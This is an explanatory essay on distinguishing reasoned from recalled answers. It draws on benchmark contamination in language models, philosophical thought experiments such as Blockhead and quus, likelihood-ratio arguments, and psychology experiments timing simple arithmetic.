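# Telling reasoning from recall when only the answer can be seen

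## What it means to derive an answer and what it means to recall one

A person who gives a correct answer may have worked it out or remembered it, and the answer can look the same either way. Teachers meet this problem whenever an exam question might have leaked. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether someone who works out a truth is better placed than someone who merely holds it. The problem has recently become practical in artificial intelligence too, because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from so much text that an outsider can rarely be sure a published question wasn't in it.

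If someone is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and replies "5050", we learn almost nothing about how they got it, because the answer is famous. In the usual story, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss found it as a schoolboy, almost at once, by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes fifty pairs of 101. For *Gauss's Day of Reckoning* (2006), an essay in American Scientist, Brian Hayes collected over a hundred tellings of the story in eight languages. The earliest, from a memorial volume of 1856, includes neither the numbers 1 to 100 nor any method, only a boy who put down a slate with a single, correct number on it. The earliest mention of pairing that Hayes could find is in a biography of 1938. The method credited to Gauss is therefore a guess that later writers made from a correct answer.

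Few people have had reason to memorize the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137, which is 9453. But many remember that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, and they can use this to calculate 137 × 138 / 2 = 9453. The sum of only the odd numbers from 1 to 137 is 4761, and that formula alone does not give it. One way to find it is to notice that the range contains 69 odd numbers with an average of 69, so their sum is 69 × 69. Another is to subtract the even numbers from the full sum. 2 + 4 + … + 136 is twice the sum from 1 to 68, or 4692, and 9453 − 4692 = 4761.

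### From recall to derivation

Recall here means retrieving from memory an answer encountered earlier. Derivation means reaching an answer by steps that depend on the details of the question and would have led to a different answer if those details were different. Many cases fall between the two.

Verbatim recall is at one end of the range between recalling and deriving. Someone who has stored only "1 to 100 makes 5050" cannot give the sum from 1 to 137. A little further along, a person uses a near neighbour, a problem they have met before whose solution needs only small changes. Knowing 5050, they can get the sum from 1 to 101 by adding 101. They can even get the sum from 1 to 137, which is 9453, by adding the 37 numbers from 101 to 137, which come to 4403, though this takes substantial calculation.

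Procedure recall means retrieving a stored method and applying it to the case at hand. The formula is the obvious example, but it is hard to classify. Its output changes with n, as the definition of derivation requires, yet the person using it may not know why it works and so may be unable to adapt it when the question changes to odd numbers. Derivation from first principles is furthest from recall, because the person finds the pairing, or some other shortcut, without having seen it before.

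Even that end involves some memory, since nobody who pairs up the numbers also derives the multiplication table. A partial memory can also leave some reasoning to do. A person who remembers the Gauss story but not the formula will find that 137 numbers do not pair off evenly. They get 68 pairs that each add up to 138, with 69 left over in the middle, and must decide what to do with it. Hayes points out that folding the series in half, writing it out twice in opposite directions, and multiplying the average by the count all give the same total by different reasoning. He also tried the sum the slow way and noticed shortcuts without looking for them, such as the fact that the units digits of every ten consecutive numbers add up to 45.

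Some answers are hard to classify as either derived or recalled. In a letter to American Scientist, Marshall Chao described learning the abacus in 1930s China by adding 1 through 100 repeatedly until he got 5050 every time. Each run was a full calculation, but after the first few he presumably also knew what the beads should show. For most real answers, then, it is more useful to ask which parts came from memory than whether the whole answer was recalled or derived.

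### Language models, benchmarks and contamination

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 independent experts, contrasts this learning from data with ordinary software, which follows hand-written instructions. A trained model can reproduce a passage from its training text word for word, even though its weights contain no readable archive of that text. The same weights also produce sentences that nobody has written before.

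Many current models produce written working, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. Asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137, a model might first write 137 × 138 / 2 and then 9453. Each step becomes input for what follows, so a harder question can get more steps than an easy one.

Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark is less reliable if models may have seen its questions, and most benchmarks are public. Exposure means that a person or model saw a question, its answer or a close variant of it before the test. Exposure through a language model's training data is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists the common ways this happens. Training crawls pick up the benchmark files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss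 the questions. Later rounds of training may use collections of questions and answers that include benchmark-like items, and some practitioners add test items to the training data on purpose.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) defines exposure more broadly. A model may have seen the test item itself, in the original wording or a paraphrase. It may have seen only the document the item was based on, or the outcome of an event that the item asks it to predict. Or it may have seen nothing about the item but many others built on the same template, as when a model trained on thousands of sums of series is asked the question about 1 to 137. The paper also includes answers that a model finds during the test, for example by searching the web. Keeping the test questions private prevents only direct exposure to the item.

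They also make contamination depend on what a test claims to measure, which seems right. A pupil who remembers n(n + 1)/2 passes fairly if the examiner wants to know whether pupils have learned the formula, but the same memory spoils the test if the examiner wants to know whether they can find such a rule for themselves.

Memorization and general rules also overlap inside models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had learned both a general rule and a set of wrong answers contradicting it. It found that the components used for the rule appeared to be a subset of those used for the memorized exceptions, so that the memorization was built on the rule. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that models can generalize from material they first learned by rote. Exposure to material in training therefore does not show how a model later produces an answer.

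### Rival definitions

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) draws the most explicit distinction, between three ways of reaching a correct answer. Memorization is reproducing a previously seen token sequence with "near token-exact fidelity", and it usually survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension is answering from learned associations that survive paraphrase, without any explicit chain of steps. Reasoning is a search that starts from the input x, moves through intermediate states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, and halts at the first state that meets a stopping condition. Both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop must depend on the states reached along the way.

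The scheme is useful. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never heard the label "appeal to ignorance" cannot work it out by thinking, so a question like that cannot test derivation. Another example concerns school word problems. A model that has seen three of them may have to reason about the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may complete the next by something like muscle memory, which is procedure recall.

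The boundaries are open to dispute, starting with the narrow definition of memorization. Someone who remembers 5050 will give it however the question is phrased, and this scheme would therefore count the answer as comprehension rather than memorization, although they have only remembered it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes that exact reproduction is a prominent definition in the literature but only one of several. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which models assemble memories from partly overlapping passages, which a test for exact token matches would miss. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites a different approach, based on how much a model would change if one example were removed from its training data. Taken literally, that approach would not count 5050 as memorized, because removing one telling of the Gauss story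 leaves hundreds more.

The upper boundary is just as unclear. Nwadike and colleagues count looking up a file on a computer as search, so a student who finds 5050 by going through a folder of old exam papers would seem to qualify as reasoning. A fixed sequence of operations does not qualify, which rules out the formula, since it takes the same three steps for every n (add one, multiply, halve). Adding the numbers one at a time comes closer to reasoning, because the stopping point depends on the question. Nwadike and colleagues also classify "grokking" as comprehension. Grokking is the late stage in some training runs when a network that had only fitted its training examples begins to get unseen ones right. If the network has by then learned a rule whose output changes correctly with the input, its answers fit the definition of derivation given above.

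The scheme can still serve its purpose of finding evidence of flexible, many-step problem solving, but it is a poor guide to whether an answer was in memory before anyone asked the question.

### What depends on the difference

The difference shows most plainly in new cases. Someone who remembers only that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050 can't give the sum from 1 to 137. Someone who remembers the formula can, but fails when asked to add up only the odd numbers. Until they are asked these questions, both look as capable as someone who could have found the formula unaided.

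Test scores are used to predict performance on new questions, so it matters whether the answers were reasoned or recalled. Angulo and colleagues imagine two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Only the first student's score is much use for predicting how they will do next term. A long enough table of questions and answers would get the same score. Language models' test scores already feed into decisions about patients, defendants and job applicants. A score may also mislead when the model has never seen the questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and practical usefulness, and attributes it to tests that leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

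Whether an answer was derived or recalled also affects who deserves credit for it. A mathematician who proves a theorem and one who half-remembers somebody else's proof may write the same proof, but only the first has discovered anything. This is why claims of discovery by AI so often lead to arguments about what the system had already been exposed to.

### Whether a remembered answer is worth less

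One can reasonably argue that the difference matters little for knowledge, as opposed to prediction or credit. In Plato's *Meno* (W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larisa with one who has never travelled it but has a correct opinion about the way, and says the second is just as good a guide. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more. Socrates replies that correct opinions tend to run away, like the legendary moving statues of Daedalus, until reasoning about causes ties them down.

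Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates questions an untaught slave boy about how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy arrives at the right answer, the square on the diagonal, but Socrates does not yet credit him with knowledge. He says the boy's opinions are newly stirred up, "like a dream", and would become exact understanding if someone asked him the same questions repeatedly in different forms. A sceptic may object that Socrates supplies most of the steps, since many of the boy's answers are just a yes or a single number. Plato calls what the boy does recollection, because he has Socrates argue that the soul already possessed the knowledge. In the terms used here, the boy's working-out would count as derivation.

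The philosopher Tyler Burge (1993), in *Content Preservation*, begins with Descartes's remark that at the end of a long deduction we do not see all the links at once and only remember having gone through them. Burge holds that the result is still demonstrative knowledge, and still a priori, meaning that its justification does not rest on sense experience. On his view, memory preserves the earlier steps along with their justification and does not add a premise to the proof. Unless memory does something like this, a proof too long to hold in mind at once would not count as a proof for the person who made it. The general position that a belief kept in memory keeps its justification is called preservationism. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, describes it as an unchallenged orthodoxy and challenges it.

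Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, object with the case of Annie, who remembers Pythagoras' theorem but has forgotten whether she once saw it proved or took somebody's word for it. If the status of her belief depends on its history, then two people could share every present belief, reason, ability and memory, yet only one would be justified a priori, because that person went through a proof twenty years ago. They grant that this argument is not conclusive, and some philosophers accept the consequence. They add that human memory rebuilds what it returns with help from other beliefs, rather than simply replaying it, so even a remembered theorem may depend on things learned by experience.

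They disagree with Burge about what kind of justification memory preserves, but both sides can accept that Annie is justified. She may be fully entitled to believe her theorem and still be unable to prove it, just as someone may be fully entitled to believe that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5050 and have no idea where to start on the sum from 1 to 137.

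## Theory: why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

Alan Turing faced this problem when he proposed his test for machine intelligence, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that people already use a version of his test, the oral examination (viva voce), to find out whether someone really understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

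Turing imagined part of an oral examination in which the candidate has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that kept this up "an easy contrivance". He took the phrase to cover devices such as a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

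A recording would fail this examination, because it sounds the same whatever the examiner asks. But the examination works only if the examiner asks something the candidate has not prepared for. If the candidate had rehearsed the questions, the conversation would provide very little evidence of reasoning, although its transcript would look exactly the same as that of an unrehearsed conversation.

### The lookup table

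A candidate might answer correctly because it had rehearsed every possible question. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces this objection to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. In 1956 they pointed out that one could in principle build a machine with a stored reply to everything anyone might say to it. They thought such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense of the word.

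The philosopher Ned Block worked the idea out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of different conversations that fit into an hour is also finite, though enormous. Block supposes that programmers with unlimited time and money list all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in a machine. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

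This machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, would give a sensible reply to anything the judge might type. Block nevertheless says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun beforehand. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process behind it, a position he calls psychologism. He claims only that some processes, such as a simple search through a huge memory, do not count as intelligent. He accepts that more than one process could count, and would still call Martians intelligent if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

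Ben-Yami (2005) disputes the conclusion in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows this. He compares it to a suitor who recites romantic poetry whispered to him by another man. The comparison is a good one, but the woman listening hears only the poetry, so it gives her little help in judging whether the words are the suitor's own.

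Blockhead can pass any test that works by changing the question. It has a separate stored reply for each version, so its answers change with the details of the question, just as derived answers do. It still recalls every reply, since all of them were in its memory before the test began. Somebody who could see only the answers would never find this out, however many questions they asked within the hour.

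### Many rules fit the same answers

In practice, an examiner sees only some of the answers a person or machine would give, and any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. Someone who gives the squares of 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 4 and 9 may be computing n², but n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) gives the same three answers, and then gives 22 instead of 16 for n = 4. Asking for the square of 4 would rule out that formula, but multiplying its added term by (n − 4) makes a new one that fits all four answers.

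Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known version of this puzzle. Kripke imagines that he has never added a number as large as 57. He is asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. A sceptic asks how he knows that this fits what he meant by "plus" in the past. Perhaps he meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All his earlier answers fit quus as well as plus, and if he meant quus, he should now say 5.

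Kripke's sceptic goes on to argue that no fact about a person settles whether they meant plus or quus, and philosophers still dispute that. For the problem of recall, it is enough that the person's past answers do not settle it. A pupil could compute quus exactly by memorizing all the sums from 0 + 0 to 56 + 56 and answering "5" to any other. An examiner who never asked about a number above 56 could go through all 3,249 memorized sums and find no mistake.

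Most of us would still reasonably bet on plus, because quus is a strange rule for anyone to have learned. But the answers fit both rules equally well, so they don't support that judgement. To find evidence, the examiner has to ask a question for which the two rules give different answers, such as 68 + 57.

### What one correct answer is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much a correct answer should change our belief about whether a person derived it or recalled it. It is the probability of that answer if the person derived it, divided by its probability if they recalled it. We multiply our earlier odds of derivation by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

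Suppose the question is a famous one, like the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Someone who derives the answer gets it right 95% of the time, because people make slips, and someone who recalls it gets it right 99% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds of derivation against recall by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If we began with even odds, the probability of derivation falls from 50% to about 49%.

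If a detail of the problem is changed so that the remembered answer is wrong, derivation becomes a little harder and succeeds, say, 90% of the time. Someone who has only the old answer succeeds 10% of the time, by luck or a good guess. A correct answer is then 9 times as likely with derivation as with recall, so even odds that the answer was derived become odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

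But the answerer may have stored a template, a method for all questions of this type, rather than a single answer. If the template gives the right answer to the altered question 88% of the time, the ratio is 0.90/0.88, so a correct answer hardly changes the odds that the answerer reasoned.

| Question and rival explanation | Correct if derived | Correct under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Probability of derivation, starting from 50% |
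|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, stored answer | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Altered question, stored answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| Altered question, stored template | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 51% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The same correct answer to an altered question can be strong evidence against one kind of memory and no evidence against another. The conclusion also depends on how likely we thought derivation was beforehand. If we had put the odds of derivation at 1 to 9, a ratio of 9 would raise them only to even.

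Wrong answers can be weighed in the same way, and some are stronger evidence than others. If we know only that the answer to the altered question is wrong, the ratio is 0.10/0.90, which lowers the probability of derivation from 50% to 10%. But suppose the wrong answer is the answer to the original question. Someone relying on memory might give it 80% of the time, and someone working the problem out might give it only 1% of the time. The ratio is then 1/80, and the probability of derivation falls from 50% to about 1%.

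### Why ten similar questions are not ten pieces of evidence

When several questions are asked to make up for weak evidence, their ratios can be multiplied together only if the answers are independent, meaning that, for someone who is not deriving, getting one right makes it no more likely that they will get the next one right. If one correct answer to an altered question has a ratio of 9, ten independent ones have a combined ratio of 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion. Answers to questions of a single kind are not independent, because one template may answer all of them.

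Suppose that people who derive their answers succeed on 90% of altered questions. Among people who do not, nine in ten have stored only single answers and succeed on 10%, while one in ten has a template and succeeds on 88%. The first correct answer is then about 5 times as likely from someone who derives as from someone who does not. By the third, luck is a poor explanation and the template is the only serious alternative to derivation, so each further correct answer favors derivation by a ratio of only about 0.90/0.88. After ten correct answers the combined ratio is about 12.5, far below the 3.5 billion that would result if everyone who does not derive had stored only single answers.

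So the last nine questions together have only raised the ratio from 5 to 12.5. A single question of a different kind, one that the template doesn't fit and that a pupil relying on it gets right only 10% of the time, would multiply the ratio by 9, to about 113. Examiners who want to know whether a pupil understands should therefore change the kind of question, not just the numbers in it.

Answers can also depend on each other because they have a common source. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two Turing tests by sending each judge's messages to the other. Both judges converse with an intelligent person, and neither learns anything about the program. Shieber writes that running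 two tests at once may provide no more evidence than running one, and perhaps none at all.

Shieber adds that this kind of evidence is hard to pass on. A judge who picks questions at random and keeps them secret can learn a lot from the replies, but someone who reads the transcript afterwards doesn't know how the judge picked the questions. If the judge kept to topics that the programmers had prepared for, the transcript would look just as good. Shieber calls this the "cooked demo" and says it has made many people in language research sceptical of published transcripts.

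### The argument from size

Block expected readers to object that his machine was too big to exist. By his rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's test uses about a hundred sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition. But if we want to know how a real person or program reached an answer, we can ignore machines that could not exist.

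In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) responds to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man producing perfect Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Since nobody knows what such a book would contain, Levesque replaces Chinese with addition. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum.

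Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The reader uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach a page with the sum on it. Levesque agrees that this person is not adding. But each of the twenty numbers can take 10¹⁰ values, so the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. He puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, though most estimates are nearer 10⁸⁰. Even on his figure, every atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A shorter book would be useless. With 10²⁰ entries, about the most Levesque thought engineers could build, it would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a random list.

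Book B is more like a pamphlet. It has a small table with the sum of every pair of single digits, and instructions for using it to add a column of twenty digits, starting with the rightmost column. The reader writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Levesque says that someone who memorized all this would have learned to add, even without knowing that the symbols stand for numbers. He also argues that, because a full table cannot exist, anyone who reliably gives the right sums must be taking the numbers apart, working on the pieces and putting the results together. He says we would call any such procedure addition.

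Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. From the age of the universe and the smallest length that physics allows, he estimates that the universe could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. Each extra bit in a message doubles the number of possible messages, so a message of about 670 bits has 10²⁰⁰ possible versions. English carries roughly one bit per letter. A conversation of 140 words, which takes less than a minute, would therefore be enough to rule out any table that could fit in the universe. Even if his estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the test would need only 800 words.

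A judge can't check every possible conversation, so Shieber adds an argument from sampling. If three quarters of the darts thrown at random at a board land on red, we can be fairly sure that a good part of the board is red. Similarly, a machine that could handle less than half of all possible conversations would have less than about a 1 in 500 chance of doing well on three quarters of a random hundred, and about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance with a thousand. Half of all possible conversations is still far too many to store. Shieber accepts that this is not a logical proof and that Block's machine remains conceivable, but he claims that the chance of error is too small to matter in practice.

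In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allows that two people might exchange as many as 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table of all such conversations would be too large for the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a computer could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up its replies. Anyone who argues that a computer can't pass therefore has to show that it would need too much time or memory, which depends on how fast those requirements grow as the test gets longer. The size of a table grows exponentially, while the size of a good method may hardly grow at all.

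Aaronson also reports the view that a compact program able to pass the test would have to contain something like concepts and an ability to reason, because nothing else would explain its small size. He finds this view very interesting but does not take a position on it. He does argue that knowing Spanish, or the rules of bridge, means having a method that answers a large and perhaps unlimited family of questions in a reasonable time. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since it is (40 + 3)(40 − 3), or 1600 − 9. Few of them could quickly find the prime factors of 1591, although the same fact answers both questions. If knowledge consists of the families of questions someone can answer, a single right answer can show only a little of it.

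### What the argument from size does not rule out

The argument works against a table of answers when the questions come at random from a space too large to store. Most tests don't choose questions this way. A table of only 10,000 rows can answer a benchmark of 10,000 fixed questions. Even when the questions are new, people tend to ask about the same topics in the same ways, so a small store of earlier questions may cover far more of the new ones than its size suggests.

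The argument also does not apply to compact methods. Someone who has memorized Book B carries out a stored procedure without having to understand it, which this report calls procedure recall. This satisfies Levesque because he wants to know whether the person can add, and they can. But we could not learn from their correct sums whether they could have worked out how to add for themselves.

Levesque's Book C makes the boundary harder to draw. Its reader has a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, along with instructions for combining these sums to add a list of twenty such numbers. Levesque counts this as adding. It is ordinary addition in base ten billion, with a bigger table to memorize. But he says that a person who only ever had to sum two ten-digit numbers, and did it by consulting the device once, would not be adding. That person looks up the whole answer,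 while the reader with twenty numbers still has to combine the stored sums. So to tell recall from derivation, we need to know both how much somebody has memorized and how much work the question leaves once they have used it.

Shortcuts are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the person in Levesque's room were given a multiple-choice test with four possible sums for each list. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so the person could add up only that column, ignore the other nine, and choose the option that ends in the right digit. If the wrong options are random numbers, this gives the right answer about 86% of the time without finding the sum. Using the last two columns raises this to over 98%. Neither shortcut needs a big table, and both work on lists nobody has seen before. Levesque's argument is convincing for exact sums because only a correct procedure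 produces them reliably. It is weaker when an examiner accepts any of several answers or offers a few to choose from.

Block had already thought of something similar. Real people misread sentences, get bored and change the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a fairly small set of stored conversations and some simple tricks. He had in mind ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It had no stored reply to that sentence and no understanding of it, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Few people who set out to test it were fooled for long, which again shows that the result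 of a test depends heavily on the questions.

One response is to define intelligence so that it excludes bad methods as well as big tables. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that sensible replies should count only if the system produces them without an explosive growth in search. Block answered that Dennett was conceding his point by setting a condition on the internal process. Shieber accepts this but holds that a long enough conversation can show whether a machine meets the condition. He seems to be right about the table. But we can't similarly calculate how long a conversation would have to be to expose a good collection of shortcuts, because that depends on the shortcuts.

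### Passwords and regeneration

Students use shortcuts too. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a common one in *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007). A teacher asks a class why a metal plate next to a radiator is warmer on the far side. The teacher has talked about conduction, convection and radiant heat during the term, so a student says, "Eh, maybe because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky says the student is guessing which word will earn a gold star, not offering a hypothesis about the plate. If conduction were the explanation, the near side should be warmer. In the companion post *Fake Explanations*, where the puzzle first appears, the far side is warmer because the teacher turned the plate around before the class came in.

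A student who understood conduction, rather than just knowing its name, could predict the next thermometer reading from a few earlier ones and would notice that this plate did not behave as it should. Yudkowsky admits that he once had a password of his own. At nine, he was proud of knowing that light was waves, but he had no idea what physicists meant by a wave. When he came across the wave equation much later, he could follow its derivation line by line and still not see why it was true. It seemed obvious only after he had thought about it on and off for three days.

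In a later post, *Truly Part of You* (2007), he proposes a test for telling the two apart. We should ask how we would regenerate an idea if it were deleted from our minds, then imagine losing the knowledge we used to answer, and ask again. One of his examples is a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and takes one out for each that returns. An apprentice who has only copied this won't know what to do after accidentally dropping in an extra pebble, but one who understands why the method works can correct the mistake, and could reinvent the method if everyone forgot it.

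The test also distinguishes a table of answers from a method for working them out. In another of his posts, *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky imagines a world in which nobody understands arithmetic and pocket calculators rely on a giant table of arithmetic facts typed in by hand. If one entry disappeared, the calculator could not replace it. Someone who knows how to carry digits can replace any missing sum, but might be stuck if they forgot how to carry. Someone who also understands place value could work out how to carry again. Repeating the test at each level shows how much of an idea a person could rebuild, which is more informative than deciding whether they "really" understand it.

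This test is mainly useful for testing oneself, since an examiner cannot delete a pupil's memories. The nearest substitute is to ask a question that the pupil's memories do not answer, which requires the examiner to know or guess what the pupil remembers. The test also measures what a person could do, which may differ from what they did on a particular occasion. A mathematician who could easily rebuild the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n will usually just remember it when asked.

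## Experiments on people: timing, self-report and brain imaging

Psychologists have timed people, questioned them and scanned their brains to find out how they reach their answers. Much of this work uses small sums such as 3 + 2, which an adult probably remembers but could also quickly work out by counting.

### How long a small sum takes

In 1972 the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman gave first-graders sums no larger than 5 + 4 and timed how long they took to press a button with the answer on it. As Barrouillet and Thevenot recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (2013), the time depended mostly on the smaller number. Each extra unit added about 410 milliseconds, as one would expect if a child asked for 2 + 4 starts at 4 and counts "5, 6". Children answered ties, which are sums of two equal numbers such as 3 + 3, faster, and larger ties did not seem to take longer,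 so Groen and Parkman thought the children remembered them.

Adults also slow down as the numbers get larger, but in Groen and Parkman's data each unit added only about 20 milliseconds. They found it implausible that adults count fifty numbers a second, so they suggested that adults nearly always remember the answer and fall back on counting about 5% of the time. If each counting step takes 400 milliseconds, counting on 5% of trials would add an average of 20 milliseconds per unit, as observed. But counting extremely fast on every trial would produce the same average.

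Other psychologists explained the slowdown without assuming that people count. Larger sums appear less often in school textbooks, so people may have weaker memories of them. Children also make more mistakes when they count to larger totals, and the wrong answers they once gave may compete with the right one. An adult who takes slightly longer over 4 + 3 than over 2 + 1 may be counting further or recalling the answer from a weaker memory. Both explanations predict the slowdown, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

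### Turning calculation into memory

If adults remember small sums, they must have stopped counting at some point. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes an experiment that took adults through the same change from counting to remembering. They checked equations such as A + 2 = C, where the number is how many letters to move along the alphabet. Beginners count through the letters, taking 400 to 500 milliseconds per step.

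The participants practised with ten letters, each combined with 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a true equation and a false one. They saw each of these 80 equations 72 times over 12 sessions. By the end, adding 5 took them hardly any longer than adding 2. In a 13th session they got letters from the other half of the alphabet, and each step again took about 400 milliseconds. They had evidently memorized the answers, because if practice had only made them faster at counting, they would have counted quickly through the new letters too.

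Logan's explanation is that every encounter with a problem leaves its own memory, which he calls an instance. When the problem comes up again, these memories race against each other and against the calculation, and the first to finish supplies the answer. The more memories there are, the faster the fastest is likely to be, but each new one helps less than the last. This leads to a formula for the average time T after N encounters:

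T = a + bN^(−c)

Here a is the shortest time the person can reach with practice, b is the most time practice can save, and c is how quickly the person learns. If a is 500 milliseconds, b is 2,000 and c is 0.5, the first answer takes 2,500 milliseconds, the fourth 1,500 and the sixteenth 1,000.

The equations with 5 did not fit this smooth curve. After about 24 encounters, people suddenly began to improve faster on them, and several said they had started learning these equations on purpose because they were the hardest. Logan had tried the task himself and remembered G + 5 = L by thinking of his own name, Gordon Logan.

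Rickard (1997) found a similar problem in two experiments with invented arithmetic. People had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they saw each problem. The formula fitted the calculated trials and the remembered trials separately, but not all the trials together. Rickard concluded that people use one method at a time instead of running both and taking whichever answer comes first. He agreed with Logan that what people learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised.

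### Do adults count 3 + 2?

Barrouillet and Thevenot reopened the question of whether adults recall the answers to even the smallest sums. They analysed the response times of 91 students who had answered all 16 sums of two numbers from 1 to 4, six times each. Excluding ties such as 2 + 2, response time rose by about 20 milliseconds for each unit in the total. Reading digits aloud took almost no longer for larger digits, so the rise was not due to larger numbers taking longer to say.

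Of the 91 students, 44 slowed down as each number grew, and only 15 showed no slowdown with either. Those 15 were also the fastest, averaging 629 milliseconds compared with 761 for the group of 44. Barrouillet and Thevenot inferred that a minority remembered the answers and that most of the others moved along a mental number line or through the sequence of number words. They think years of practice have made this counting fast and automatic.

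In *The use of procedural knowledge in simple addition and subtraction problems* (2012), Fayol and Thevenot sometimes showed people the arithmetic sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. A plus sign alone can't bring a particular answer to mind, but it might prepare people to use a general procedure. Seeing the sign early made people faster at addition and subtraction but not at multiplication, which suggested that they calculated sums and differences but recalled products. It didn't reliably speed up ties, such as 3 + 3, which is consistent with people recalling those answers too.

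The benefit for ties was not statistically significant, but it was 29 milliseconds, the same as the average for the other additions, so the result is only weak evidence that ties are different. When Chen and Campbell (2015) repeated the test with 144 Chinese and Canadian adults, showing the operation sign early also helped with multiplication and ties. If people remember those answers, the benefit can't be evidence of counting.

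Campbell and Beech (2014) used a test closer to Logan's. If people count to get 4 + 3, practising it should also make them faster at 3 + 2, because they would be practising the same procedure. Practice did not carry over in this way among 64 Canadian students. It did carry over between sums with zero, such as 3 + 0 and 8 + 0, which people can answer with a single rule. It also carried over in a later experiment with alphabet arithmetic, a task in which people do count.

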